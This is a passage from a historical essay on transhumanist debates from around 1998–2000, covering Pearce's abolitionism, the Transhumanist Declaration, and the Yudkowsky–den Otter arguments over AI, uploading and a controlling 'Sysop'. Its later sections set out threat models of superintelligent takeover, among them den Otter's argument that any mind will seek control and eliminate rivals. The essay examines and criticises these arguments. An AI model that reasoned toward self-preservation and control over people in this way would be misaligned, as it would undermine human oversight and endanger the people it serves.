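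Hanson accepted that change might become much faster. He told the list he hadn't said the Singularity wouldn't happen, only that its supporters had offered no coherent argument for it. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) estimated that the world might move to much faster growth in about a century and a half. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) treated hunting, farming and industry as successive modes of growth, and said he was basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century. He meant a change in the whole economy, and he still saw no reason to expect one project to leave the rest behind.

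Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this again in 2008, in blog posts that Yudkowsky's institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). By then Yudkowsky wanted to design an AI's goals with great care, but he still expected a single AI to outgrow everyone else, and Hanson still expected growth to spread through the economy. Hanson estimated that year that if the next transition resembled the last two, growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold and the world economy would double every week to a month (quoted in Econlib, 2008). From a doubling time of 15 years, those factors actually give three weeks to three months. An economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year. Even if no single mind won, ordinary people would have almost no time to pass new laws and would have to hope that the uploads and AIs respected the old ones.

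## The case for ending suffering and sharing the gains

Hanson expected evolution to go on shaping minds after uploading, and to favour uploads that kept working through hardship. David Pearce, a British philosopher, wanted to end evolution's control over how minds feel. In his online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would abolish suffering in all sentient life over the next thousand years or so. He was one of several transhumanists who cared most about making the world morally better. Others, such as James Hughes, wanted above all for everyone to get a share of the new technologies.

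### The abolitionist project

Pearce argued that pain and discontent exist because they helped our ancestors' genes to spread, however bad they were for the ancestors. He thought evolution also explains why good fortune doesn't keep people happy. Feedback mechanisms in the brain pull mood back towards its usual level, so lottery winners and newlyweds soon feel much as they did before. Because of this "hedonic treadmill", Pearce thought people could become lastingly happy only by changing their brains, not through any political or economic reform.

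Pearce wanted to start with the mesolimbic dopamine system, a group of brain cells closely involved in pleasure and motivation. He estimated that it had only 30,000 to 40,000 neurons. Engineers would multiply these cells and weaken the signals that inhibit them, aiming at first for perhaps a hundredfold increase in the capacity for well-being. Too much dopamine can contribute to psychosis, so they would also boost serotonin, which he linked to patience and empathy.

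Until gene therapy was ready, Pearce wrote, people would take slow-acting drugs. He argued that nicotine is addictive because it takes effect about seven seconds after a smoker inhales, and that crack cocaine would do much less harm if its rush were delayed by ten days. He was encouraged by iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug of the early 1950s that made many patients exceptionally happy without requiring ever larger doses. Eventually, parents would choose genes that gave their children a high level of well-being from birth.

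People who always felt perfectly happy would have no reason to pull their hands out of a fire. Pearce's solution was to keep differences in feeling but make every feeling pleasant, so that a drop in pleasure would warn people of harm as pain does now. In an interview with Raal (2025), *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce put today's range of feeling at −10 to +10 and imagined one of +70 to +100. An injury might then take someone from 95 to 72.

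Nobody knows whether such a drop would be as hard to ignore as pain. Pearce pointed to naturally cheerful people who function well. But they still feel pain, so they are evidence that people could be much happier on average, not that people could do without suffering. He called his own neuroscience "hand-waving". Thirty years later, he told Raal that progress in gene editing and cultured meat had encouraged him, but that mood-improving drugs had hardly advanced.

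### Why suffering comes first

Pearce had a practical argument and a moral one. The practical argument was that people already spend much of their time trying to be happy, and changing the brain would work better than anything else they try. This argument should have appealed to den Otter, who came to see pleasure as the most sensible goal, but it gives a selfish person no reason to care about anyone else's pain.

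The moral argument rests on negative utilitarianism, the view that the only moral task is to reduce suffering. A negative utilitarian can enjoy happiness and want it for others, but doesn't think it makes up for anyone's pain. Pearce also thought that value is a real property of experiences, as redness is, and that someone in agony knows agony is bad. Yudkowsky had argued for superintelligence on the grounds that we don't know what is right, but if Pearce was correct, everyone who has been in pain already knows part of the answer.

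A sceptic can accept that my pain is bad for me and still ask why it gives you a reason to act. Pearce told Raal that someone who could feel another person's pain directly would see that it was bad and try to stop it. But they would then be in pain themselves, so their trying to stop it doesn't show that they had a reason to help before they felt it.

Pearce also recognised that if suffering is self-evidently bad, pleasure seems self-evidently good. He replied with Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about a city whose happiness depends on tormenting one child. Pearce would walk away, but so would many people who value happiness highly and think it wrong to use one person for the benefit of others, so the story is weak support for his view.

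### How extinction looks to a negative utilitarian

Suppose the future would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, and count painless extinction as zero. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, values this future at +999 and wants it to happen. A strict negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, values it at −1 and prefers extinction, no matter how much happiness is added. *The Hedonistic Imperative* accepts that people would be obliged to end the world if that were the only way to end suffering.

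Less extreme views can also leave open whether the end of sentient life would be bad. *Pessimism about the Future* describes an asteroid that is about to destroy all sentient life permanently. The collision would be bad for creatures whose lives would have gone well and good for those whose lives would have gone badly, so judging it overall requires weighing one group against the other.

Pearce nevertheless opposed any attempt at extinction. In *The Pinprick Argument* (BLTC Research, 2005), he argued that nobody could plan the end of the world without causing distress, and that most people would never agree to it. Because such a plan was certain to fail and would only add to suffering, he thought a negative utilitarian should argue against it and work for goals that other people share. He also predicted that humans would soon settle the solar system, and that no war, pandemic or asteroid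 would kill everyone before then.

These objections are to carrying out extinction, and they no longer hold if somebody can do it without warning. Some extropians expected machines that could do this. Pearce told Raal that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, although in practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life.

He faced the same difficulty with a paradise that contains a single pinprick, since strict negative utilitarianism implies that it would be better to destroy it. He answered that people's fear of being wiped out would be worse than the pinprick, but people who don't know about the danger can't fear it. He admitted that this answer needed more work.

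The philosopher Simon Knutsson argues that it is a mistake to reject negative utilitarianism for a rival theory on these grounds, because equally persuasive arguments count against the rivals. Classical utilitarianism, for example, seems to favour killing everyone if happier beings would take their place.

Human extinction could be a bad outcome even for a negative utilitarian, because wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them. If humans account for a tenth of the world's suffering, including what they inflict on farm animals, their extinction would remove only that tenth. A negative utilitarian should then want humans to survive if they would have more than a one in ten chance of soon abolishing all suffering. Settling other planets could change this calculation by greatly increasing the number of creatures that suffer. Not everyone who puts suffering first shares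 Pearce's priorities, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering Focused Ethics* (2023) includes an essay on reasons not to prioritise his project.

Pearce later argued that ending suffering would make extinction less likely. In *David Pearce on Longtermism*, he suggested that longtermists, who believe our actions matter most for their effects on the very distant future, should want to turn everyone into "fanatical life-lovers". He thought powerful people who fail are often tempted to bring the world down with them, and gave the example of Hitler's order in March 1945 to destroy Germany's infrastructure. He also expected people to care more about the far future once they might live to see it.

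Pearce said he distrusted his own judgement because the conclusion suited him so well. His proposal might reduce the danger from people who want destruction, but it would do little about a laboratory accident or a badly designed AI. He also thinks that digital computers can't be conscious. If so, a civilisation that uploaded itself would end all experience, including happiness.

### A declaration that both camps could sign

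Pearce and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Bostrom kept his web pages on Pearce's site at the time, and he wrote in *What Is Transhumanism?* that Pearce's "paradise-engineering" might become feasible.

On 27 March, Bostrom (1998) asked the Extropians list to comment on *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, a seven-point draft to which More, Pearce and den Otter had already contributed comments. The draft listed suffering and ageing among the things people might be able to redesign, and claimed a moral right to use technology to extend one's abilities. Its fifth point was that it would be "tragic" if technophobia and needless prohibitions kept people from the benefits, and also if intelligent life went extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies.

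The last point was that transhumanism is politically neutral. Tom Bell objected that transhumanists should condemn a political movement that banned scientific research. Bostrom replied with new wording, which said transhumanism would support no particular party, politician or platform but would "advocate the well-being of all sentience", including animals, AIs and any extraterrestrials. Bell's objection didn't require the commitment to all sentience, which brought the text much closer to Pearce's concerns. Bell had also complained that Bostrom was stating a policy rather than a principle, so Bostrom proposed calling the document a declaration. On 8 April, in *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) announced a version that would "have to do for now".

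Bostrom also asked list members how they would define transhumanism in one sentence. Den Otter offered several definitions the next day, none of which mentioned suffering. In one, transhumanists seek immortality, intelligence, strength and beauty, and in another, transhumanism is "the ongoing empowerment of the individual".

Pearce and den Otter could both support the Declaration because it didn't rank its goals. The board of Humanity+, as the association was later called, adopted a revised text in March 2009. In this version, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) treats reducing existential risks, preserving life and health, and relieving grave suffering as urgent priorities that deserve heavy funding. It gives no guidance for when these priorities conflict, as they would if the techniques for curing depression also made it easier to engineer a plague. Apart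 from this shared text, Pearce and den Otter seem to have developed their programmes in parallel, without replying to each other's arguments.

### Hughes on access and regulation

James Hughes, who later became the association's executive director, called his position democratic transhumanism. In his history of the movement's politics and his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued that people should be free to alter their bodies and minds, and that democratic governments should make sure the technologies are safe and available to all.

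Hughes thought libertarian transhumanists needed the state more than they realised. In his view, catastrophic threats from new technologies require government action, and voters who don't trust the safeguards will demand bans. He also expected enhancement to deepen inequality unless social policy prevented it, and thought posthumans would need a strong liberal state to protect them from persecution.

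Some extropians gave the public reason to worry. In an exchange Goertzel quotes, Moravec's interviewer refused to compare people at the bottom of society with "failed reptilian strains", and Moravec replied, "But I would."

If enhancements make people richer, access matters most at the start. Suppose each round of enhancement raises a buyer's income by half, and only people who bought the previous round can afford the next. After five rounds, buyers earn more than seven times as much as people who missed the first. National regulation is harder to rely on for AI, because a government can make a clinic prove its treatments are safe but can't stop another country from building a dangerous AI. Hughes therefore wanted stronger global democratic institutions, which libertarians on the list were unlikely to welcome.

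### The extropian answer to utopia

Max More rejected this kind of politics before the association existed. He wrote in version 2.6 of his principles, from 1996, that extropians would not accept coercion even for the purported "good of the whole". He grouped democracy with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as systems people were leaving behind, and expected power to be shared among individuals coordinating through the market.

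Five months after Bostrom announced the Declaration, More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, asked the list to comment on a new draft. The finished version was less hostile to government. More dropped the remark about democracy and described all laws and economic structures as means to happiness and progress. He still rejected any plan for a perfect society. He wanted an "extropia" instead of a static utopia, an open framework in which people could form whatever institutions they liked, or even join a community with strict rules, provided they were free to leave. He would allow choices he thought foolish, in line with his preference for many small experiments over one central plan.

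Pearce's plan is less vulnerable to this objection than it first appears. He expected much of the change to come from parents choosing happier children, without anyone directing them, and the descendants he imagined would keep exploring new kinds of experience. But animals can't consent to having their genes rewritten, and Pearce suggested that future societies might outlaw re-creating ordinary human consciousness as cruel. He also thought that supremely happy minds might be unable to take negative utilitarianism seriously. They might also fail to notice if they had lost something valuable, and More would want someone to be able to point it out.

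More's framework has a different weakness, because it works best when failed experiments hurt only the people who agreed to them. If 1,000 groups each try something that has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, humanity has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. An open society therefore needs some way to stop the most dangerous experiments, even when every participant is a volunteer.

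### Bostrom's attempt to combine them

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) made exploring posthuman life the central goal. He thought humans might be no better at imagining the best posthuman lives than chimpanzees are at imagining ours, but that such lives could still be good by our own standards. He borrowed the philosopher David Lewis's idea that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it fully and were thinking as clearly as possible. People who explore posthuman life may therefore discover what they already valued.

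Bostrom set three conditions for this exploration: global security, technological progress and wide access. He called security "nonnegotiable" because extinction would end the exploration. He wanted wide access so that, ideally, everybody would have the chance to become posthuman. To explain why, he imagined someone painlessly killing all six billion people then alive and replacing them with six billion similar ones. The world would contain about as much happiness and suffering as before, but Bostrom thought the replacement plainly wrong because "human beings are not disposable." For the same reason, he didn't want posthumans to replace existing people.

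Bostrom agreed with More that individuals should choose their own enhancements, and cited eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism as warnings against top-down plans to create better people. But he accepted limits on choices that substantially affect others, and suggested better surveillance to detect illicit weapons programmes. Like Hughes, he also wanted to extend democracy and the rule of law internationally.

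Ending suffering, Pearce's main concern, was not one of Bostrom's conditions for exploring posthuman life, although Bostrom included the well-being of animals among transhumanist values and hoped to eliminate unnecessary suffering. A world could meet all three of his conditions while wild animals went on suffering as they do now.

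## Whether AI or uploading offered the better odds

Extropians who agreed that survival mattered could still disagree about which technology gave them the best chance of it. In March 1999 Yudkowsky explained to den Otter why he would accept almost any kind of Singularity. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", and he supplied dates:

| Event | Earliest | Most realistic |
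|---|---|---|
| Seed AI becomes a Power | 2006 | 2020 |
| Nanowar | 2003 | before 2015 |
| A human becomes a Power | 2025 | 2040 |

Given these dates, Yudkowsky expected the war to come before the AI that was supposed to prevent it. AI would come first only if it arrived early or the war came late, which is presumably why he rated the odds so low. Anyone hoping to become a Power by uploading would have to survive another twenty years in a world with nanoweapons.

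Winning the race would not guarantee survival either. Yudkowsky called how the Powers would treat people "a fifty-fifty coinflip", in a passage that Brown quoted the next day. If "making it" meant only reaching a Singularity, humanity's chance of both reaching one and surviving it was about 15 per cent. Yudkowsky still thought the coin flip offered about ten times the chance of all other happy outcomes combined.

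Den Otter thought Yudkowsky ranked the dangers in the wrong order. He described nanotechnology and conventional warfare as "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and considered a Power far more dangerous.

### Whether nanowar would come first

Billy Brown doubted grey goo because even simple assemblers would be very hard to design, and more ambitious devices would be harder still. Brown wrote that utility fog, a swarm of tiny robots that link up to form objects, would have more distinct parts than our whole civilisation. But bacteria show that small self-copying machines are possible, so Brown's argument is about how long people would take to design one.

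In January 1999 Brown added that nuclear war wouldn't end civilisation. He thought it would kill huge numbers of people and set industry back to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades, and then there would be a Singularity anyway. Yudkowsky found this reassuring, but wondered whether people would do any better the second time. He was more worried about weapons than accidents. He accepted that "active shields", defensive nanomachines that destroy stray replicators, might stop a malfunctioning assembler, but thought that military "red goo" would always defeat them.

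In a March 2000 exchange that Robert Bradbury quoted, a member called Zero Powers asked why the threat of retaliation wouldn't prevent nanowar as it had prevented nuclear war. Yudkowsky had already argued that, compared with nuclear weapons, a country could develop nanoweapons with less warning to its rivals, would gain more by using them, and would have a better chance of destroying an enemy's weapons in a first strike. A nuclear power that expected a rival to develop nanoweapons might attack before they were ready.

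Den Otter took more comfort from the nuclear record. When Yudkowsky claimed in 1999 that trying to suppress a dangerous technology only does more damage, den Otter replied that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea, and that otherwise "we probably wouldn't be here right now." Yudkowsky then limited his claim to suppressing research. He fully supported preventing proliferation, to the point of wanting Zyvex to conquer the world as soon as it had nanotechnology, and he thought somebody should have done the same with the atomic bomb. Den Otter answered that an American attempt would probably have ended in nuclear holocaust, because the Soviet Union wasn't far behind and the United States had used up its bombs on Japan.

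In January 2000 den Otter suggested that years or even decades might pass before anyone used nanoweapons in a full-scale war. Yudkowsky held that people "always" use technologies with military potential. The atomic bomb fits that rule, but by 1999 no country had used one in war for 54 years, and that restraint matters more for survival than the first use does. Still, inspectors can look for the rare materials and large factories a bomb needs, while a self-copying weapon might need neither. Den Otter himself thought nanotechnology and AI much harder to contain than nuclear weapons.

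### How hard uploading would be

In July 1999 Yudkowsky restated his dates, assuming that technology kept advancing at its current rate. He expected nanotechnology in 2015, AI in 2020, uploading in 2040 and uploading for ordinary people in 2060. He argued that den Otter's plan would therefore require someone to prevent nanowar for 45 years and AI for 40. Den Otter replied that he only needed the first uploads, which reduced the figures to 25 and 20 years, and he called this "still very hard, but feasible". He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's own plan left five years between nanotechnology and AI, which was plenty of time to destroy civilisation.

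The more dangerous nanoweapons would make the world, the more the difference between waiting five years for AI and 25 for uploading matters. At a 10 per cent risk of destruction each year, the world would have a 59 per cent chance of lasting until AI and a 7 per cent chance of lasting until uploading. At a 1 per cent risk, the chances would be 95 and 78 per cent. At that lower risk, someone who expected a 50 per cent chance of surviving a Singularity of uploads and a 40 per cent chance of surviving one started by an AI would do slightly better to wait for uploading.

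Den Otter next disputed the dates. Yudkowsky had written that almost everything Drexler described would follow within a year of the first assembler. Den Otter asked why uploading should then take another 25 years, and guessed that it would arrive in about 2020. He had also looked up Yudkowsky's source for 2040, an article by Ralph Merkle, and found that it neither gave that date nor accounted for nanotechnology.

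Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, said he couldn't find the date there either. He noticed that Merkle was proposing a detailed wiring diagram of the brain, which Yudkowsky didn't think would preserve a mind. In new estimates, he expected military goo three months after nanotechnology arrived, spaceships after six months, shields against accidental goo after a year, a working lunar colony after two years and uploading after four.

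This was a large concession, because four years after 2015 is 2019, a year before Yudkowsky expected AI. He could no longer argue that uploading would take too long. He now had to rely on the claim that nobody would live through those four years, and on the hope that AI, which needs only computers, might arrive before nanotechnology. He expected the American government to confiscate any assembler that Zyvex built, leading to a dictatorship or a nanowar, and he didn't see "where the lunar colonies would come from."

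Den Otter wanted to wait out the danger on Mars, but Brown objected that an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, or several million people if it is also to do research. Den Otter replied that the colony would only have to last a couple of decades, that a handful of people make the real innovations, and that machines could do most of the other work. He was probably too optimistic, because his colonists would have to finish inventing uploading, and even brilliant researchers need instruments and computer chips they can't make themselves.

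Brown also thought uploading was much harder than its supporters realised, and advised them to start with neural interfaces and other brain enhancements. These would make people smarter long before a complete upload was possible, and by the time it was, many people would already be running mostly in software. Brown's plan was close to den Otter's own idea of gradual uploading. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic and called the first uploads "suicide volunteers". He argued that turning a human into a Power without destroying the person would take a Power's help, so somebody would have to build the AI first.

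Yudkowsky also thought AI would be easier to hide. He wrote that people could at least try to run an AI on a network of securely connected home computers, whereas brain surgery needs a hospital and uploading needs a huge laboratory or nanotechnology.

In July Yudkowsky argued that working on AI was ten times better than working on uploading, because den Otter had at most a 1 per cent chance of being among the first six people to upload, while an AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent. He meant to be generous to uploading by giving it an optimistic figure and AI a pessimistic one. But the figures covered only den Otter's chance of joining the first group and the chance that an AI, once built, would be benevolent. To compare the plans, he also needed the chance that each technology would arrive before a disaster, and the chance that the uploads would survive.

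Those missing factors probably favour AI. Den Otter, however, thought thousands could upload together and had never proposed a group of six. He expected that few people would bother to apply. He put the odds of survival at better than 10 per cent for everyone and up to 50 per cent for those taking part. He asked whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that kills its user 90 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky said he would, because den Otter had offered him no better alternative.

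By January 2000 den Otter was saying that, without hard data, people must assume a 50 per cent chance that AIs would cause our extinction. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky replied. Den Otter explained that he privately thought the risk was much higher and had picked a less controversial number for the sake of discussion. He gave a 25 per cent chance of reaching paradise, which he distinguished from surviving.

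### The Sysop

Yudkowsky reopened the argument on 12 March 2000 with the post that gave *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* its name. He thought den Otter was prejudiced against AIs. He wrote that humans and AIs were points on one continuum of possible minds, so if a group of uploads could be set up to treat its members well, programmers could build an AI to do the same. He called that AI the Sysop, after the system operators who ran computer networks.

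The Sysop would be a seed AI that became superintelligent and then carried out its original instructions "for lack of anything better to do". To stop uploads from harming each other, it would have to stay more intelligent than any of them. It would also need either overwhelming physical defences or, as Yudkowsky thought more likely, control over the uploads' access to the outside world. Just as an ordinary program can reach a computer's disk only through the operating system, an upload could act on physical matter only by asking the Sysop. Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel restrictive, because the Sysop would grant any request that harmed nobody. He thought a seed AI with such instructions was realistic before 2015, but uploading a thousand people at once by then was not.

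Den Otter had asked who would monitor the Sysop. He also accused Yudkowsky of breaking his own rules. Yudkowsky held that only an unrestricted superintelligence could find out what is right, yet a programmer who told the Sysop to prevent harm would be claiming to know already. But Yudkowsky meant the instructions to apply only if no objective morality existed, and he later confirmed that any objective purpose would override them. This made his position consistent, but it also meant den Otter would be safe under the Sysop only if it found no moral truth that required his death.

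Den Otter suggested ways to make the Sysop less dangerous. He could accept a temporary one that brought everyone to roughly the same level and then shut down or merged with them. Five days later he proposed building three to ten Sysops that would act only on a majority vote, as the computers on the Space Shuttle did. He called this group an "Assembly of Independent Powers" and joked that its members might begin by trying to assassinate each other.

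Voting protects against independent faults. If each of three Sysops has an independent 10 per cent chance of turning hostile, the risk that at least two do so is only 2.8 per cent. But if the danger comes from a mistake in a design they share, the risk stays at 10 per cent. Yudkowsky made this objection, writing that several individuals with the same architecture were "just asking for trouble", and preferred to put the redundancy inside one mind. The Shuttle's engineers had dealt with this problem by adding a fifth computer with separately written software. Den Otter could have asked for Sysops of different designs, but somebody would then have had to work out how to make each design safe.

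Yudkowsky also noticed that den Otter wanted AIs of his own, "mindless" Sysops that would run an upload's affairs while the upload enjoyed itself. Yudkowsky replied that if people could safely build a Sysop that obeyed den Otter, they could build one that protected humanity, because the choice of master doesn't affect whether the design works. This is a good argument against den Otter's claim that superintelligent servants are inherently unreliable, but it doesn't show that he should be indifferent about whom they serve.

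### A small share or the whole Solar System

Yudkowsky asked whether den Otter would rather have one six-billionth of the Solar System for certain or a one-in-six-billion chance at all of it. Den Otter chose the certain share but objected that the odds were unrealistic, because he would be competing with a small elite rather than all of humanity. He added that an AI was not a certainty either.

Yudkowsky then estimated the odds and reward of each option. As den Otter quoted him, building an AI gave a person a 10 to 70 per cent chance of having 10^47 particles to compute with, while uploading gave a 0.0000001 to 0.1 per cent chance of having 10^56. Each person would get about 10^47 particles if a billion people divided 10^56 equally.

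If more particles are better in strict proportion, the calculation goes against Yudkowsky:

- **AI:** between 0.1 × 10^47 and 0.7 × 10^47, or 10^46 to 7 × 10^46 particles on average.
- **Uploading:** between 10^-9 × 10^56 and 10^-3 × 10^56, or 10^47 to 10^53 particles on average.

Even the worst case for uploading beats the best case for AI, and this does not depend on the exact numbers he picked. A fair lottery for the whole Solar System is worth, on average, exactly one equal share, while the AI offers at most a 70 per cent chance of an equal share. Yudkowsky also counted the rest of the galaxy, but that multiplies both prizes by 10^11, so uploading still comes out ahead.

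His case therefore needs value to level off as particles increase. The worst odds for AI, 10 per cent, are a hundred times the best odds for uploading, 0.1 per cent. AI is therefore the better gamble across both ranges only if owning the whole Solar System is less than a hundred times as good as owning an equal share. Yudkowsky thought this obviously true and dismissed the difference between the prizes as irrelevant. Den Otter had in effect agreed when he chose the certain share, and he wrote that he cared more about controlling threats than about collecting particles. But he had a reason to hesitate, because if extra matter and energy would let him live proportionally longer, and every year counted equally, the larger prize would be worth about a billion times more.

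Den Otter had earlier asked Yudkowsky how he arrived at a 30 per cent chance of success with AI. Yudkowsky admitted that he had pulled the number "out of thin air", but he was willing to defend a range of 10 to 70 per cent. He argued that nobody could justify a higher figure, partly because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of older civilisations in a universe that ought to contain them. Justifying a lower figure would require definite knowledge that programmers can't give an AI stable goals. Den Otter thought the range optimistic but reasonable.

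He conceded too easily. A plan can be unlikely to succeed even if nobody knows a specific reason it will fail. If a safe Sysop needs four independent things to go right, and each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of success is about 6 per cent.

### Deterrence among uploads

Den Otter disputed the 0.1 per cent figure. Yudkowsky had assumed that a thousand people would upload and only one would survive, giving each a one in a thousand chance. Den Otter thought the uploads would make a deal backed by mutually assured destruction. If this had worked for "tribes of highly irrational monkeys", he wrote, it should work for rational Powers, and if it failed, he would still have his one chance in a thousand. He said he would rather fight a thousand peers than one vastly superior Power. He therefore put the odds for uploading at 10 to 70 per cent, the same as for the Sysop.

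Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He gave a stable balance among fully developed Powers a 20 to 40 per cent chance, depending on whether physics allows an attacker to destroy a rival before it can strike back. But he wrote, "I really don't think you can get there from here". He argued that uploads would improve themselves as a seed AI does, so a tiny lead would quickly grow. The first upload able to rewrite its own source code would become the only Power, or would immediately build a Sysop to stop anyone else from building one. A smaller group would give each member better odds of winning, but it would be less likely to obtain the necessary nanotechnology.

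Yudkowsky also doubted that a human mind could survive upgrading. Damage to the right side of the brain can leave people unaware that an arm or leg is paralysed, and they become angry when anyone tells them. He asked how den Otter would know that an upgrade had not done something similar to him. A seed AI would at least be designed to tolerate change, so Yudkowsky suggested that den Otter might do better to write a Sysop and let it upgrade him.

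This narrowed the disagreement to the chance that a group could get from a laboratory to a balance of power without anyone pulling ahead. If the balance then had a 40 per cent chance of holding, uploading would beat a 10 per cent chance with the Sysop as long as the group had more than a 25 per cent chance of reaching it. If the Sysop's chance were 30 per cent, as Yudkowsky originally guessed, the group would need more than a 75 per cent chance. Yudkowsky put the group's chance close to zero, and den Otter never explained how his group would stop anyone from pulling ahead.

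Others on the list were less impressed by the debate. One member objected on 17 March that both men assumed they had a significant say in the outcome. He thought thousands of industrial, academic and military laboratories would decide it, and he called the idea that either man would become or create the first Power "simply a fantasy".

### How the forecasts fared

Yudkowsky's forecast of nanowar failed, and Brown's doubts about nanotechnology held up much better. By December 2026 nobody had built a general-purpose molecular assembler, let alone a weapon based on one. Zyvex's successor, Zyvex Labs, sells instruments that pattern silicon surfaces almost atom by atom, which is far from a factory that can copy itself. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, which covers a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of AI, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky had once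 claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but allowed that a person can be overconfident and inconsistent and still be right.

The AI forecast was too early, but much closer than the uploading forecast. Yudkowsky's *Plan to Singularity* aimed for 2010, though he had hoped for 2005 and thought 2020 was realistic. In 2020 the best language programs wrote fluent text but couldn't do a programmer's job. By late 2026 AI was writing much of the software at the companies that develop it and doing some of the research used to build its successors, though it had not yet become a Power. AI also advanced in a way Yudkowsky hadn't expected. Companies train the leading systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars, so a secret project on home computers is no longer a realistic way to build the most advanced AI.

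Brain emulation has moved much more slowly. According to den Otter, Merkle predicted in a 1989 article that the technology available in ten to twenty years would be enough to map the human brain on a budget of about a billion dollars. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Yudkowsky was also right that a wiring diagram is not a mind. Biologists had mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm by 1986, but forty years later they still had no simulation that reproduced everything the worm does. Models based on the fly's diagram can predict which neurons take part in some simple behaviours, such as feeding and grooming.

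Neural interfaces came sooner, as Brown had expected, and let some paralysed people control a computer by thought, but they don't make anyone more intelligent. Yudkowsky's earliest date for a human Power, 2025, has passed, and his realistic one, 2040, looks early. The FlyWire researchers used AI to trace the fly's neurons and then corrected its mistakes by hand. Mapping something as large as a human brain would take far better AI, so den Otter's route now depends on advances in the technology he wanted to hold back.

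## Whether intelligence brings good goals or only a drive to survive

The odds that Yudkowsky and den Otter gave for surviving an AI depended on what they thought a superintelligence would want. In March 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that they agreed that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. They also agreed that nobody knew whether such a mind would acquire its own motives or keep its original ones through what he called "momentum". Den Otter accepted Yudkowsky's argument that if some force pushed all minds towards the same goals, builders could do nothing about it, and it would push uploaded humans as hard as AIs. But Yudkowsky thought such a force, if it existed, would lead to moral truth, while den Otter expected it to lead to self-preservation and probably the pursuit of pleasure.

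### Whether goals converge as facts do

In a message that den Otter quoted in August 1999, Yudkowsky called altruism "the default state of intelligence" and said that selfishness takes work. By altruism he meant acting on the truth, not kindness. He thought an accurate picture of the world gives no special place to the mind that holds it. A mind that favours itself would have to add an assumption to that picture, and Occam's razor rules out assumptions made without a reason.

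This argument applies Occam's razor to goals, but the razor helps people decide which account of the world is likely to be true. A mother who prefers her own child to a stranger's need not believe anything false. Equal concern for everyone, like her preference, is an addition to an accurate picture of the world, which doesn't by itself give a mind a reason to do anything.

On 15 March 2000, Yudkowsky argued more carefully that if goals converge at all, they should converge as facts do, because what we usually call facts are the only "convergent mental structures" known to be independent of people's starting opinions. He wrote that he would be as surprised to find "might makes right" in a superintelligence as to find a taste for chocolate, since both come from human evolution. Den Otter replied that goals are "observer dependent by default" and asked for evidence to the contrary. Yudkowsky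 then narrowed his claim, saying that only goals biased towards their owner come from evolution. Even if every goal depends on the mind that has it, programmers might still build a machine whose goal is to serve everyone equally.

Yudkowsky overlooked that minds with different aims can also want the same thing because it is useful to all of them. Two armies with opposite aims both want fuel, for example, but that doesn't show which army is right. Den Otter's argument was about this kind of convergence.

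### From survival to control

Den Otter set out his reasoning on 18 March:

1. A mind that wants to do something has to stay alive to do it.
2. Staying alive requires control over its surroundings, "the more the better".
3. Other intelligent beings reduce that control, so the mind must rank them by the threats and benefits they bring.
4. It can live at ease only with minds that will certainly remain insignificant, or that are completely and permanently like-minded.

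He expected any truly intelligent system with some motivation to develop a drive for self-preservation spontaneously. He thought a system without goals would just sit there forever.

The first step is sound for most goals, and Yudkowsky had already accepted that survival may be a "ubiquitous subgoal". The second is true only up to a point, because control takes resources, and a mind that uses all its resources on defences has none left for its original goals.

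The third step doesn't show that a mind should eliminate its rivals. Suppose an AI has a 2 per cent chance of being destroyed by a rival if it leaves the rival alone, and a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed if it attacks. If it cares only about survival, it should leave the rival alone. Den Otter's own case for deterrence among uploads relied on the same reasoning. Self-Aware Systems (2009), the website of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, gives further grounds for cooperation: two minds may have goals that help each other, may be able to keep out of each other's way, or may care about each other.

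None of this protects people from a mind that is far stronger than they are and doesn't value them, since it could remove even a small threat with almost no risk to itself.

Yudkowsky saw that what matters is whether the AI values humans. He wrote that Den Otter's reasoning was like saying that an operating system whose purpose is to provide the best environment for its programs will kill them all because it can't trust them. He had already remarked that it makes no sense to destroy humans because they threaten the goal of protecting humans, but that destroying them because they threaten "the goal of manufacturing shoes" might be valid. This was a large concession, because most goals, like making shoes, leave humans out. It came three years before Bostrom's paper about the paperclip maximiser.

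Den Otter objected that some minds would exist outside the Sysop's control, such as aliens or AIs that had become superintelligent independently, and that the Sysop would have to fight or bargain with them under the harsh rules of evolution. Yudkowsky answered that its conduct towards outsiders wouldn't change how it treated people inside, because it "does not have *habits*". He was describing a design nobody had built, but den Otter gave no reason to expect such a change.

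### Whether survival as a means becomes selfishness

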